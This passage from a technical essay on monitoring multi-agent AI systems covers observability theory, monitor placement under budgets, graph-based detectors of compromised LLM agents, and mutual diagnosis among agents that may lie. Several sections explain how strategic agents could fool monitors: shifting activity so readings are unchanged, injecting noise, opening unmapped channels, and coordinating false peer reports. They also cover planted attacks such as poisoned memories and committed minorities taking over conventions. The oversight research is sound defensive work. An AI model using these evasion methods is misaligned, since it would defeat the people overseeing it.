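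The method proves that these measurements are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. To test sufficiency, Liu and colleagues generated 1,000 random reaction systems with up to 221 compounds and applied an algebraic version of the rank test to each. The chosen measurements passed in every system whose reactions were all connected. Whole-cell networks are too large for that test, so the claim that 5–10% is sufficient is an extrapolation from smaller systems.

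### Effects that cannot be told apart

In linear systems, one monitor per root component is often too few. Suppose agents a and b add orders to agent c's queue at constant rates of 4 and 6 per hour. A monitor on c shows the queue growing by 10 orders an hour. The queue would grow just as fast if the rates were 3 and 7, so more readings don't reveal the individual rates. Yet the graph method requires only one monitor, because c is the only root component.

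A dilation is a set of agents that directly affects fewer agents than it has members. For example, if two unobserved agents a and b affect only agent c, with strengths k_a and k_b, they form a dilation. Lowering a's state by k_b × λ and raising b's by k_a × λ then leaves every reading unchanged, for any number λ.

For linear systems, an algorithm called maximum matching solves the problem. It pairs as many agents as possible with an agent they affect, never using the same partner twice. Every agent left without a partner gets a monitor, and so does any root component that still has none. In the example, a can be paired with c, which leaves b without a partner, and c has none because it affects no other agent. With monitors on b and c, the overseer reads b's rate directly and subtracts it from the growth of c's queue to get a's rate. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of linear random networks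 with 10,000 nodes, matching required noticeably more monitors than there were root components.

An agent has a self-link if its state affects how that state changes, and it can then be its own partner. Suppose a's rate halves every hour while b's stays constant. If the queue grows by 10 in the first hour and 8 in the second, a's rate in the first hour must have been 4 and b's must have been 6. If every agent has a self-link, there can be no dilation, because any set of agents affects at least its own members.

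In a star of 100 agents where the 99 outer ones all feed the hub, self-links greatly affect how many monitors the overseer needs. It needs 99 if the outer agents' rates are constant, but in theory one monitor on the hub is enough if every rate shrinks at a different pace.

These graph results concern structural observability, which means that the system is observable for at least one choice of strengths for the arrows. It is then observable for almost every choice, and the exceptions have probability zero when the strengths vary independently. I don't think an overseer of software agents can rely on that independence, because many of its agents may be copies of one program, with the same strengths. For example, if a and b both halve their rates every hour, the queue grows by 10, then 5, then 2.5, whether they started at 3 and 7 or at 4 and 6.

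Nonlinear systems can hide information in other ways. Suppose c's queue grows by the number of batches that a sends times the batch size that b sets. Four batches of six and three batches of eight both add 24, so the queue alone can't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues give a similar example but argue that such coincidences are very rare in large nonlinear systems. They checked several standard models, including models of neurons and competing species, and found in each that observing the variables chosen by the graph method was enough to reveal the rest.

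Aguirre, Portes and Letellier (2018), in *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability*, later reported that the graph method underestimates how many variables need measuring, citing two papers, one of them by Letellier. A weakness they identify is that the method treats all arrows alike, although a nonlinear effect can vanish in some states. In the Rössler system, a standard set of three equations with variables x, y and z, all three variables belong to one component, so the method accepts a monitor on any of them. But x affects z's rate of change only through a product with z, so the effect vanishes when z is zero. The reading of z and its first two rates of change are then not enough to reveal both x and y. A revised method removes nonlinear arrows before looking for root components, but its conditions are still necessary rather than sufficient. It is therefore safer to treat the 5–10%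 as a lower bound than as a set of monitors that will be enough.

### Inferring only the key agents

An overseer rarely needs the state of every agent. Functional observability asks only whether the readings determine the states of the key agents. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, use a matrix F with one row for each quantity the overseer wants to know. The condition is:

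rank [O; F] = rank O

The wanted quantities must already be combinations of what the readings provide, so adding the rows of F to Kalman's matrix must not raise its rank. With a monitor on agent 2 of the chain, agent 1 meets this condition but agent 3 does not. With a monitor on c in the dilation, the total of a's and b's rates meets it but neither rate alone does, so an overseer who cares only about the total flow of orders needs no second monitor.

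Montanari and colleagues also give a version that uses only the graph. It has two conditions:

- A path of arrows leads from every key agent to some agent with a monitor.
- No key agent belongs to a minimal dilation, meaning one that contains no smaller dilation.

Dilations elsewhere in the graph are harmless, and so are non-key agents with no path to a monitor.

The paper treats a self-link on every key agent as enough to guarantee the second condition, but other agents can still mask a key agent. Suppose key agent a clears half its backlog every hour and b adds to that backlog at a constant rate. A monitored queue c grows each hour by the size of a's backlog plus a constant amount from d. If a's backlog is 4, b adds 2 and d adds 6, the backlog stays at 4 and c grows by 10 an hour. If the backlog is 6, b adds 3 and d adds 4, the backlog stays at 6 and c also grows by 10 an hour, so c's growth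 doesn't reveal the size of a's backlog. Self-links on all the agents would rule out the dilation.

Once dilations are handled, each key agent only needs a path to a monitor, so choosing the fewest monitors is a set cover problem. Each possible monitor covers the key agents that have a path to it, and the greedy algorithm from the previous section finds a good selection. If A and D are the key agents among the six, one monitor on E or F covers both, but if they are B and C, each needs its own monitor.

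Observing only selected targets can take far fewer measurements than observing a whole network. In the metabolic networks that Montanari and colleagues analysed, full observability required measuring 8–16% of all metabolites. When they picked 1% of the metabolites at random as targets, measuring 0.17–0.24% of all metabolites was enough to observe those targets. In a network of 1,000 metabolites, that is about two measurements instead of 80 to 160. So few were needed because one well-placed measurement could cover 78–85% of all metabolites. Real disease markers are not a random sample, though, so they could need more or fewer measurements. The calculation counts paths and does not measure how accurate the estimates would be.

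Engineers turn readings into estimates with a state observer, a model that takes in the readings and gradually converges on the true states. A standard one, the Luenberger observer, estimates every variable that has no monitor. A functional observer estimates only the key variables and any others needed to estimate them. In one of Montanari and colleagues' examples, with ten variables and two monitors, a Luenberger observer had to track eight variables and a functional observer two. After one monitor was removed, the key variable was still observable, but the functional observer had to track seven variables, which shows that using fewer monitors can require more computation.

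### Catching false data in a power grid

Montanari and colleagues also tested whether functional observers can detect a meter that reports false data. They simulated a standard test grid with 54 generators, 64 loads and 118 buses, the points where generators, loads and power lines meet. They placed phasor measurement units on 18 randomly chosen buses.

The simulated grid ran steadily for one second before a small random disturbance hit the generators. From then on, the control centre received a copy of the values at a neighbouring point instead of one meter's true readings. To detect this attack, the researchers designed 100 functional observers, each using a different half of the meters, to estimate what the suspect meter should read, and measured how far the transmitted data departed from each estimate. They repeated this for 100 disturbances, with and without the attack, which gave 10,000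 comparisons in each condition.

After about a quarter of a second, the gap between data and estimates was clearly larger under attack, and detection became reliable. After a full second, even the hardest attack to detect was clearly visible. Functional observers were also up to 100 times faster to design than full ones. Speed matters here because the method needs many observers, and engineers have to redesign them whenever the grid's operating point changes.

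The simulation favoured the defender. The observers used a linearised version of the same equations that generated the data, and they started from correct estimates. The attacker controlled one meter and copied a neighbour's values instead of computing false ones that would fit the model. The result supports cross-checking as a way to catch crude falsification in a well-understood system, but it is weaker evidence that cross-checking would catch an attacker who knows how the checks work.

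A second simulation used a nonlinear model of an epidemic spreading between American cities through air travel. The overseer wanted to estimate infections in 15 cities with poor testing. The greedy algorithm chose four other cities whose data on deaths would be enough to estimate these infections. The resulting estimates predicted the timing of the epidemic's peaks much better than running the model from guessed starting values. A conventional full-state observer would not have worked because the full system was unobservable.

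### Designing the links and preparing for failures

So far the links have been fixed in advance, but sometimes the designer can choose them. In *Structurally Observable Distributed Networks of Agents under Cost and Robustness Constraints*, Kruzick, Pequito and colleagues (2017) study agents that update their states using their neighbours' states. Every link has a cost, including a link from an agent to the overseer.

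Suppose reading an agent directly costs $10 a day. Among three agents, a link between P and Q costs $2, one between Q and R costs $3, and one between P and R costs $4. Reading all three directly costs $30. Reading only Q and adding links so that P and R affect it costs $10 + $2 + $3 = $15. Without self-links, P and R would form a dilation, but self-links are free in this model and the designer can give each agent a different one.

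If no agent ever fails, a minimum spanning tree connects every agent to the overseer at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms find it quickly. To allow for up to k failures, Kruzick and colleagues give each agent k + 1 routes to the overseer that share no intermediate agents, so that at least one route survives. They show how to find the lowest-cost network of this kind in polynomial time.

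In simulations with 50 agents, networks designed to tolerate three failures often tolerated many more. When ten randomly chosen agents failed, every remaining agent still had a route to the overseer about 80% of the time. The guarantee assumes that agents fail before the readings start and that the overseer knows which ones have failed. It doesn't cover an agent that fails silently partway through the readings or pretends to have failed.

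Adding monitors can also protect against failures when the links are fixed. *Minimum Sensor Placement for Single Robust Observability of Structured Complex Networks* (2015) considers the loss of any one monitor or link. For a linear system without failures, matching quickly finds the smallest sufficient set of monitors. Finding the smallest set that still works after any single loss is NP-hard.

One spare monitor can back up several others. Suppose three agents feed a queue at constant rates, and the overseer monitors the queue and two of the agents. Adding a monitor on the third agent backs up both of the existing agent monitors, because the overseer can calculate any one missing rate from the queue's growth and the other two rates. The queue's monitor needs a separate backup.

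The 2015 paper builds on this idea with a method that starts with a smallest working set of monitors, lists the possible backups for each, and then uses weighted set cover to choose backups that serve as many monitors as possible. In an example with nine variables, three monitors were enough without failures, and four were enough if any one failed. Combining two separate working sets would have taken six. But the same method needed five monitors when it started from a different set of three.

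The loss of a link works similarly. In an example with six variables, one pair of monitors could withstand the loss of any single link. Another pair, equally good when nothing failed, needed two more monitors to do the same.

### Why the fewest monitors can give poor estimates

The discussion so far assumes that readings are exact and that a system is either observable or not. Real readings contain errors, and working backwards through several agents can magnify those errors.

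In the chain, the overseer calculates agent 1's setting by adding agent 3's first and third readings and subtracting twice the second: 10 + 22 − 30 = 2. If each reading can be off by one order, the result can be off by four, which is twice the true value. In a similar chain of ten agents, with ten hourly readings, the estimate for the first agent can be off by 512.

Waiting longer between readings reduces the error if the agents stay predictable. Agent 1's effect on the queue grows with the square of the elapsed time, so taking readings ten hours apart reduces the maximum error from 4 to 0.04. But this works only if agent 1 keeps the same setting for 20 hours.

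The star's single monitor has a worse problem, because small errors in its readings can cause large errors in its estimates. Suppose two agents feed the hub, and each hour one rate falls to 50% of its previous value and the other to 51%. The overseer can tell them apart in principle, but with three hourly readings, an error of one order in each can shift an estimated rate by as much as 300 orders. Estimation would be hopeless with ninety-nine agents whose rates were distinct but similar.

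In 1975, Bernard Friedland proposed one measure of this, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix OᵀO divided by its largest, where Oᵀ is O with its rows and columns swapped. The eigenvalues measure how strongly the readings respond to different changes in the agents' states. A ratio of zero means that some change has no effect on the readings, while a small positive ratio means that some change has an effect that noise can easily hide.

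For three hourly readings of agent 3 in the chain, the ratio is about 0.016. Kalman's test does not require a second monitor on agent 1, but adding one raises the ratio to about 0.095. These values depend on the units chosen for each state, so they are useful mainly for comparing placements within one model.

Aguirre and colleagues apply an extension of this measure to the Rössler system. The score, averaged over the system's motion, is 0.133 for a monitor on y, 0.022 for one on x and 0.006 for one on z. The graph method does not distinguish between the three, although the best score is about 22 times the worst.

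Kruzick and colleagues face the same problem in networks they design themselves, because random link strengths can produce a matrix that has full rank but causes numerical errors. They suggest that agents calculate in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, which avoids rounding. This is possible for numbers that agents compute for the overseer, but not for quantities like the length of a queue, which don't follow modular arithmetic.

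Little is known about how many extra monitors noise requires. Liu and colleagues expected noise to increase the number but left the size of the increase to later work. Montanari and colleagues introduced random errors into the model and found that functional and full observers did about equally well, but they list a general theory of functional observers under measurement and modelling errors as an open problem. An overseer should therefore treat the minimum number of monitors as a starting point and add more where estimates are least reliable.

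### When the premises fail

The hardest premise to meet is that the system's dynamics are known. Liu and Barabási list three things needed to predict a complex system: a map of its links, the laws governing how its parts affect one another, and the parameter values in those laws. For communication systems, they write, researchers may have an accurate map but often lack the laws. Similarly, the retailer's logs show which agents exchange messages but contain no formula for how one agent reacts to another. The next section discusses whether anyone can fit a useful model of this kind to language-model agents.

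A wrong rule can fit the readings perfectly. Suppose that agent 3 in the chain also completes three orders an hour without the overseer knowing. The readings become 10, 12, 16 and 22, and the overseer concludes that agent 2 started at two orders an hour, when the true rate was five. Every later reading will also fit the wrong rule, so collecting more will never reveal the error. The overseer could find it only by directly observing agent 2 or what agent 3 completes.

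Learning agents make this harder because their rules change with experience. If they learn slowly, the overseer may be able to keep up by updating its model often, as grid engineers do when the operating point moves. But the model of a fast learner may be out of date before the overseer has enough readings to use it. Waiting longer to reduce noise makes this worse.

Assuming fixed links is reasonable for power lines, since operators usually know which lines are in service, but not for software agents, which can start using a new channel at any time. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation described earlier, for example, devised their own way to communicate. If agent 2 starts sending half its orders to a different queue, a monitor on agent 3 will make agent 2 look half as busy as it is. The robust designs protect against losing a link, but not against new links missing from the map.

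The remaining premise is that agents do not change their behaviour because they are being watched, but strategic agents have good reason to change it. In a dilation, agent a can send one order fewer and agent b one more without changing any reading. Even in the fully observable chain, agent 2 can send agent 3 a steady five orders an hour whatever agent 1 tells it to do. The overseer would then correctly infer that agent 2 adds five orders an hour to the queue, but wrongly infer that agent 1's setting is zero. A strategic agent can also add small random variations to its output, which the inference will magnify like any other noise.

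None of the studies above tests agents that adapt to their monitors. The power-grid simulation comes closest, but its attacker repeats a fixed trick instead of adjusting to the observers. Strategic agents undermine the premises that agents' rules are known, that their links stay fixed, and that their behaviour doesn't depend on the monitoring. Agents that learn without trying to hide anything mainly undermine the first premise, and sometimes the second if they also learn whom to contact.

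The negative results are much more robust. If no path of arrows leads from an agent to any monitor, no reading can reveal what that agent is doing. This is true whether the agent is linear or nonlinear, learning or strategic. Identifying such agents requires a complete map of the links, but not their strengths. An overseer of strategic agents can use the graph to find these blind spots, but should not stop observing an agent directly just because a path leads from it to a monitor.

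## Choosing what to observe in systems of language-model agents

Nobody has an exact formula for how one language-model agent reacts to another, but researchers have begun to fit approximate formulas to records of past runs and to use those formulas to choose which parts of a run to observe. How well this works depends partly on what the records contain.

### What an overseer can record, and the cost of reading it

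A trace holds an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs, but an overseer can see the model's internal activity only by controlling the machine that runs it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes MindGuard, a detector that finds poisoned tools from a model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input affects the result. Its average precision is 94–99%, but a company that rents a model over the internet can't read those weights. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching a model's internal activations for attacks whose text looks harmless, but such a company couldn't use that method either.

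How much to record depends on what the operator wants to find out. *PropGuard* (2026) uses agents' responses to estimate, with little overhead, which agents are at risk, but it needs full execution records to trace a bad message back to its source.

A second model can read every step in these records. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* that each check takes about 1,500 tokens and 2.2 seconds. If each of the retailer's 1,000 agents takes 200 steps a day, checking them all would take 300 million tokens and 122 hours of model time every day. The judge models also blocked 17–54% of harmless work. Reading only a sample of traces takes less compute but misses whatever happens in the rest.

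### AgentSoV: a model of how errors spread

*AgentSoV*, published in October 2026, applies a factory technique called stream of variation to runs of language-model agents. In a factory, if one machine drills a hole in the wrong place, the error carries over to every later machine, and engineers can trace it back from measurements taken at later stages.

Its running example has three agents: an Orchestrator that plans, a WebSurfer that looks things up and a Coder that analyses the results. A user asks which two countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have the capitals furthest apart. The run takes six steps, which the method groups into three stages: retrieval, reasoning and final response. A stage is a set of steps that do one job, so it can include several agents.

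Two equations describe stage k:

x(k) = F x(k − 1) + N u(k) + H z(k) + noise

y(k) = M x(k) + noise

- The hidden state x(k) summarises the errors that the run is carrying at that stage.
- The input u(k) is the information that the stage receives, such as an instruction.
- The disturbance z(k) is any new error that enters at that stage.
- The reading y(k) is a set of numbers computed from the recorded output.

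The matrix F determines how much of an earlier error carries over into the next stage, and N sets how inputs affect the state. H specifies where new errors enter, and M specifies which parts of the state appear in the reading. Kalman's test covers this kind of system, but the overseer now wants to know the disturbance.

Suppose the WebSurfer wrongly answers Jakarta and Bangkok. The paper gives illustrative values for F and H, with a state made of three numbers for retrieval, reasoning and verification errors. With those values, errors of size 1 have the following effects:

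| Source of the error | State at the retrieval stage | State at the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer, during retrieval | 1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.32 |
| Coder, during reasoning | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Each row is a propagated signature, the pattern that an error leaves at the stage where it occurs and at every later stage. We multiply the state by F to get from the first stage to the second, and M then converts the state into readings. The Coder's error leaves no mark on the retrieval stage because retrieval happens before the error.

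Failure attribution means working out which step or agent caused a run to fail. With signatures, it takes four steps:

1. Fit the model to runs without faults, and use it to predict the readings of the failed run as if nothing had gone wrong.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual readings.
3. Find a small set of disturbances whose signatures together explain the differences. A penalty for each stage blamed keeps the set small.
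4. Blame the stage with the largest disturbance, or every stage in the set if a run can have several faults.

A stage with a strange output can therefore escape blame if an earlier error explains it better.

The hidden state covers less than its name suggests. In two of the paper's three datasets, the readings come from a program that converts text into a list of numbers and a second step that compresses the list to 16 numbers. In one of those two, the state is just the 16 numbers for the agent's response. A plan that an agent never writes down affects the model only through what the agent later says.

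### How often it finds the fault

The paper tests the method on three datasets of recorded runs:

- BFCL has 164 runs of tool use, 103 of them with a fault to locate. A single agent produced them all, so here the method traces errors between turns.
- Magentic-One has 94 runs by an Orchestrator and three specialists, and 54 of them failed.
- AEGIS has 156 test runs in which five agents make ten calls between them. Its creators injected the faults, often into several agents at once.

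The rival methods include GPT-5.5 with three prompts, which tell it to read the whole run at once, go step by step, or keep halving the suspect part. MASC and OAT learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them. The paper also tests a version of its own method that learns from labelled faults.

| Method | BFCL: exact step | Magentic-One: exact step | AEGIS: exact set of faulty agents |
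|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.7% | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5, best prompt for each dataset | 16.5% | 31.5% | 16.5% |
| MASC | 5.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| OAT | 8.4% | 27.2% | 4.9% |
| *AgentSoV* | 37.5% | 39.3% | 46.8% |
| *AgentSoV* with labelled faults | 36.9% | 36.3% | 33.6% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than random guessing on both BFCL (9.7%) and Magentic-One (3.7%) when it went step by step, which was the most expensive way to use it. On BFCL, this took 16 seconds and about 3,600 tokens per run, while *AgentSoV* took 0.02 seconds on one thread of a laptop processor and used no tokens.

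*AgentSoV* is the best method in every column, but it still identifies the wrong step in about six out of ten failures on BFCL and Magentic-One. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on Magentic-One is about four runs out of 54. The task on AEGIS is easier, and GPT-5.5 comes close there. Its top choice is one of the faulty agents 87% of the time, compared with 90% for *AgentSoV*.

The paper tests whether modelling the spread of errors helps by setting F to zero, which treats each stage separately. Accuracy drops by ten percentage points on BFCL, three on Magentic-One and 0.1 on AEGIS, though the version with labelled faults loses 11 points on Magentic-One. The evidence is clearest for errors that spread between one agent's turns, and mixed for errors that spread between agents.

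### Choosing observations under a budget

Suppose the overseer can take only some of the readings. If the only reading is the reasoning number at the reasoning stage, a retrieval error of size 1 and a reasoning error of size 0.45 both produce 0.45. Repeating that reading would reduce noise, but the overseer still couldn't tell the two errors apart without more information, which a reading of the retrieval stage could provide.

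*AgentSoV* chooses readings with a standard rule from the design of experiments. Each possible observation has an information matrix, which measures how strongly it responds to each possible error compared with normal variation. The rule picks the set S, with at most b observations, that maximises

log det(sum of the information matrices in S + ηI)

Here det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix and η is a small positive constant that keeps the determinant above zero. For a diagonal matrix, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Maximising the logarithm is the same as maximising the determinant.

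Suppose there are two possible errors, one in retrieval and one in reasoning, and three possible observations. Observation A is the WebSurfer's answer. Its information matrix is diag(4, 0), so it responds only to retrieval errors. Observation B is the WebSurfer's saved page, with diag(3, 0), and observation C is the Coder's notes, with diag(0, 1). Let η = 1, and let the budget be two observations.

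| Observations | Sum plus ηI | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| A | diag(5, 1) | 5 |
| B | diag(4, 1) | 4 |
| C | diag(1, 2) | 2 |
| A with B | diag(8, 1) | 8 |
| B with C | diag(4, 2) | 8 |
| A with C | diag(5, 2) | 10 |

B scores 4 on its own and C scores 2, but C is the better addition once the overseer has A. Adding C doubles the determinant, while adding B multiplies it by only 1.6 because B repeats information about retrieval that A already provides.

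A with C has a larger determinant than A with B only when η is below 2. At η = 10, the redundant pair, A with B, scores higher, with 170 against 154 for A with C. The paper sets η to 0.000001, which imposes an extreme penalty for leaving any error without a reading. The determinants are then about 4 for A with C and 0.000007 for A with B.

This score has diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee applies to the gain over the score with no observations. The guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of attribution. The rule also adds up the information from separate observations, so it does not count information that appears only when two observations are combined, as with two colluding agents' private notes.

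On Magentic-One, observing 10% of the stages gave the same attribution accuracy as observing all of them, but these runs are short. Random guessing finds the right step 13.6% of the time, which suggests that a typical run has only seven or eight candidate steps, so 10% may be a single stage. Fitting the model also required full records of fault-free runs beforehand. On BFCL, by contrast, accuracy improved with wider coverage.

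The paper also hid all the outputs of one agent at a time. On AEGIS, hiding Agent 4 hurt attribution the most, but hiding Agent 1 or Agent 5 improved it. According to the paper, those two agents' outputs obscure the signatures of faults. With an accurate model, extra readings could not worsen the best possible inference, because the overseer could ignore them. The improvement therefore suggests that the fitted model misjudges what is normal for these two agents. An overseer could run the same test on its own past failures before committing resources to monitoring an agent.

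It is hard to know how typical these results are, because the paper found no dedicated benchmark for placing monitors within a budget and had to adapt datasets that others built to test attribution.

### Which agents are key

An agent can be important because it affects what the whole system does or because its output helps explain what went wrong, and these are often different agents.

The clearest evidence on influence comes from *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), which simulates up to 100,000 agents playing the naming game. In this game, two linked agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and over time the population usually settles on one word. Because calling a live model for every move would have cost too much, the simulation uses tables of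 how likely each of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, is to choose each word given what the agent remembers.

The next experiment tested how easily a minority could overturn a settled convention among 10,000 agents. The minority consisted of committed agents, which always used the other word. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that flips the population in at least half of the runs.

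| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, few large hubs | Median critical mass, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents (hubs) | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, an attacker needs about 260 agents at the hubs, 1,600 at random positions or 3,490 at the edges. The attacker never needed more agents at the hubs than at random positions in any condition, but the size of the advantage varied. The mean for hubs was 9%, well above the median.

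Hubs have so much influence because they take part in more conversations. In the main simulations, an agent with 55 links has about 13 conversations per round, while one with four links has about one.

Message filters would miss this attack because each message is an ordinary word and the agent sending it just looks stubborn. A monitor has to follow the same agent for a while to notice the stubbornness. Hubs are good places to watch because each round provides 13 times as much evidence, though the monitor also has more to read.

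An overseer who watched only the most influential stages of Magentic-One would have missed the start of many failures. *AgentSoV* measures a stage's influence by removing its input from the fitted model and calculating how much the final reading changes. The effect ranged from below 0.1 for several middle stages to about 1.1 for the most influential one. The stages where failures began averaged about 0.5, and many were below 0.3. Removing the WebSurfer's outputs hurt failure attribution most, although the WebSurfer only carries out the Orchestrator's instructions.

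An overseer worried about a takeover of shared conventions should therefore observe the hubs first. An overseer who wants to trace errors should choose outputs that distinguish between the likely sources, even if those outputs come from minor agents.

### Detectors that use the interaction graph

Other methods look for compromised agents directly. The earliest of these, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), runs after each round of conversation. It converts every agent's messages into numbers and attaches them to the interaction graph, with each agent's history at its node and the exchanges between agents on the links. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The system cuts the outgoing links of agents with high scores.

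Training G-Safeguard requires labeled examples, so the researchers planted attackers in teams of agents using false instructions, poisoned memories and misused tools. In one test, attackers spread wrong answers to multiple-choice questions through a randomly connected team of GPT-4o-mini agents. The share of agents giving wrong answers rose from 29% to 54% after three rounds, but stayed at 29% with G-Safeguard. The detector stopped the spread but did not repair the damage already done, and the researchers acknowledge that some agents are always compromised before it can act.

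A graph neural network applies the same rule at every node, so it can work on graphs of any size. G-Safeguard, trained on teams of eight agents, cut the share of corrupted agents from 51% to 12% in a system of 65 and from 23% to 2% in a system of 80.

G-Safeguard is weaker against attacks it wasn't trained on. A common measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad agent a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, tested G-Safeguard on poisoned memories. Its AUROC was 0.94–0.96 when it had been trained on poisoned memories, but only 0.60–0.64 when it had been trained on false instructions. Their own detector learns from normal conversations alone, with random noise added to the numbers representing some agents to imitate attacks, and flags agents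 that differ from the rest. Its AUROC on the same test was 0.73–0.79.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, improved on this with XG-Guard, a detector that also compares individual words so that it can catch a few suspicious ones in a long response. It scored between 0.87 and 0.996 across six attack settings and four network shapes (chain, tree, star and random). A later system, *SAIGuard* (2026), kept the attack success rate at 5% or lower on the same four shapes over several rounds of conversation.

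In the tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, the detectors always flagged the three most suspicious agents, and BlindGuard's tests had exactly three attackers. Real overseers lack this advantage because they don't know how many attackers to look for. The advantage doesn't affect AUROC, but it inflates the figures for how well the defence stopped attacks.

Yu and colleagues ran a harder test, on unsafe behaviour that arose while agents worked on tasks, without a planted attacker. On 2,000 such runs, G-Safeguard with its original training scored 0.51, BlindGuard 0.46 and XG-Guard 0.49, all close to chance. BlindGuard and XG-Guard look for an agent that behaves differently from the others, but in these runs the agents tended to go wrong together. Retraining G-Safeguard on runs from the same system raised its score to 0.70.

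The shape of the network mattered as well:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | Random networks | 0.70 |
| Random networks | Chains, trees and stars | 0.80–0.85 |
| Chain, tree or star | The same shape | 0.86–0.88 |
| Chain, tree or star | Another of these shapes | about 0.85 or higher |
| Chain, tree or star | Random networks | 0.56–0.60 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content, rather than unfamiliar network shape, is the main obstacle. Their figures support this for moves between regular shapes, where the scores barely change. But on random networks, a detector trained on a regular shape scores at least 0.1 lower than one trained on random networks. Training on varied shapes is safer, particularly if the detector will keep meeting new ones. That would happen if designers built a custom network for each query, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025)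 advocate in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

Retraining on local data is difficult when several companies own the agents and none wants to share its logs. Yu and colleagues built a detector, FGLGuard, that lets each company train on its own records and share the resulting model parameters and some validation scores. It gives each agent the highest suspicion score among itself and the agents that send it messages, because an action that looks harmless may have a harmful source. In a live test, FGLGuard reduced the success rate of attacks from 40% to 23%. Each check takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

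### From small teams to large live populations

Monitoring a large live population of agents is harder than diagnosing failures in small teams, and most of these studies leave out at least one of the difficulties.

Attribution starts from a run that has already failed, so its accuracy figures don't include false alarms. Suppose ten of the retailer's 1,000 agents are misbehaving, and a detector flags 10% of harmless agents, the limit that Yu and colleagues set in their live test. One round of checks would flag 99 harmless agents. Even if the detector also caught all ten misbehaving agents, about nine in ten alarms would be false, and people would need about 18 hours to review all 109 alarms at ten minutes each. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a much worse detector, which flagged two-thirds of harmless activity.

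Timing is another difficulty. *AgentSoV* identifies an error partly by its effects on later stages, and those effects do not exist yet when the overseer most needs a warning. Just after the WebSurfer's mistake, the overseer has only one abnormal reading. The method also needs someone to divide the run into stages, which is feasible for a task with a beginning and an end. A population that works continuously on overlapping tasks has no obvious stages and no final answer. Xu and colleagues make a related objection that many graph detectors assume agents speak in synchronised rounds, although real systems mostly don't work that way.

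The studies are also small. *AgentSoV* covers systems of one, four and five agents, and the largest test of G-Safeguard used 80 agents. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation of the OpenAI incident, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their own simulation is far larger, but its agents can only choose between two words.

In a large population, these tools are therefore most promising for monitoring small teams that repeat the same kind of task. The overseer can collect enough normal runs from these teams to fit a model, retrain it when the work changes, and use past failures to check which outputs are worth observing. This approach does not cover what happens between teams.

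Scale could also change how systems fail. If one agent in a team goes wrong, a detector can compare it with the others. But according to Arora, no agent in the OpenAI breach looked suspicious on its own. The closest small-team test is the one in which agents went wrong together, where BlindGuard and XG-Guard did no better than chance. If all the agents drifted in the same direction, adding more would not help such a detector. It would need an outside standard, such as records from before the drift began or a rule about what the agents may do.

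## Agents that report on one another, when some may lie

The detectors in the previous section were separate programs that the overseer trusted. If a trusted monitor for every agent is too expensive, the overseer could have the agents check one another, but some of their reports may be lies.

### Why the truthful need a majority

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied this problem for computers made of many units that can test each other. Their model, which appeared in a journal in 1967, has three rules:

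- Each agent tests some of the others and reports whether each is truthful or corrupt.
- A truthful agent's reports are always correct.
- A corrupt agent can report anything.

These results were meant for broken hardware, but they assume nothing about what a broken unit reports, so they also hold for corrupt agents that coordinate their lies.

Suppose five agents form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C, C tests D, D tests E and E tests A. B reports that C is corrupt, C reports that D is corrupt, and the other three reports are favourable. If at most one agent is corrupt, it must be C. If two may be corrupt, D could also be corrupt, because only C tests it.

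No amount of testing helps unless the truthful agents outnumber the corrupt ones. Suppose 500 of the retailer's 1,000 agents are corrupt. The truthful agents approve one another and accuse the corrupt ones, and the corrupt agents can approve one another and accuse the truthful ones. The reports could be exactly the same if the two halves swapped types, so the overseer can't tell which half to believe.

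### The cost of finding every corrupt agent

If up to t agents may be corrupt, finding all of them requires at least t testers for each agent. Suppose up to 100 agents may be corrupt and agent X has only 99 testers. If all 99 are corrupt, they can give the same reports whether X is truthful or is the hundredth corrupt agent, and X can behave the same way in both cases, so the overseer cannot tell which is true. With 1,000 agents, the overseer therefore needs at least 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests.

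Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that t testers per agent are also enough, as long as a majority of agents are truthful and no two agents test each other. The overseer can number the agents around a circle and have each one test the next 100. Working out the answer from the reports takes little computation by comparison. Thulasiraman and Su, in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, describe a method whose running time grows as n^2.5, or about 32 million steps for 1,000 agents.

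Finding just one corrupt agent takes far fewer tests. A design by Preparata and colleagues needs n + 2t − 2, which is 1,198 here.

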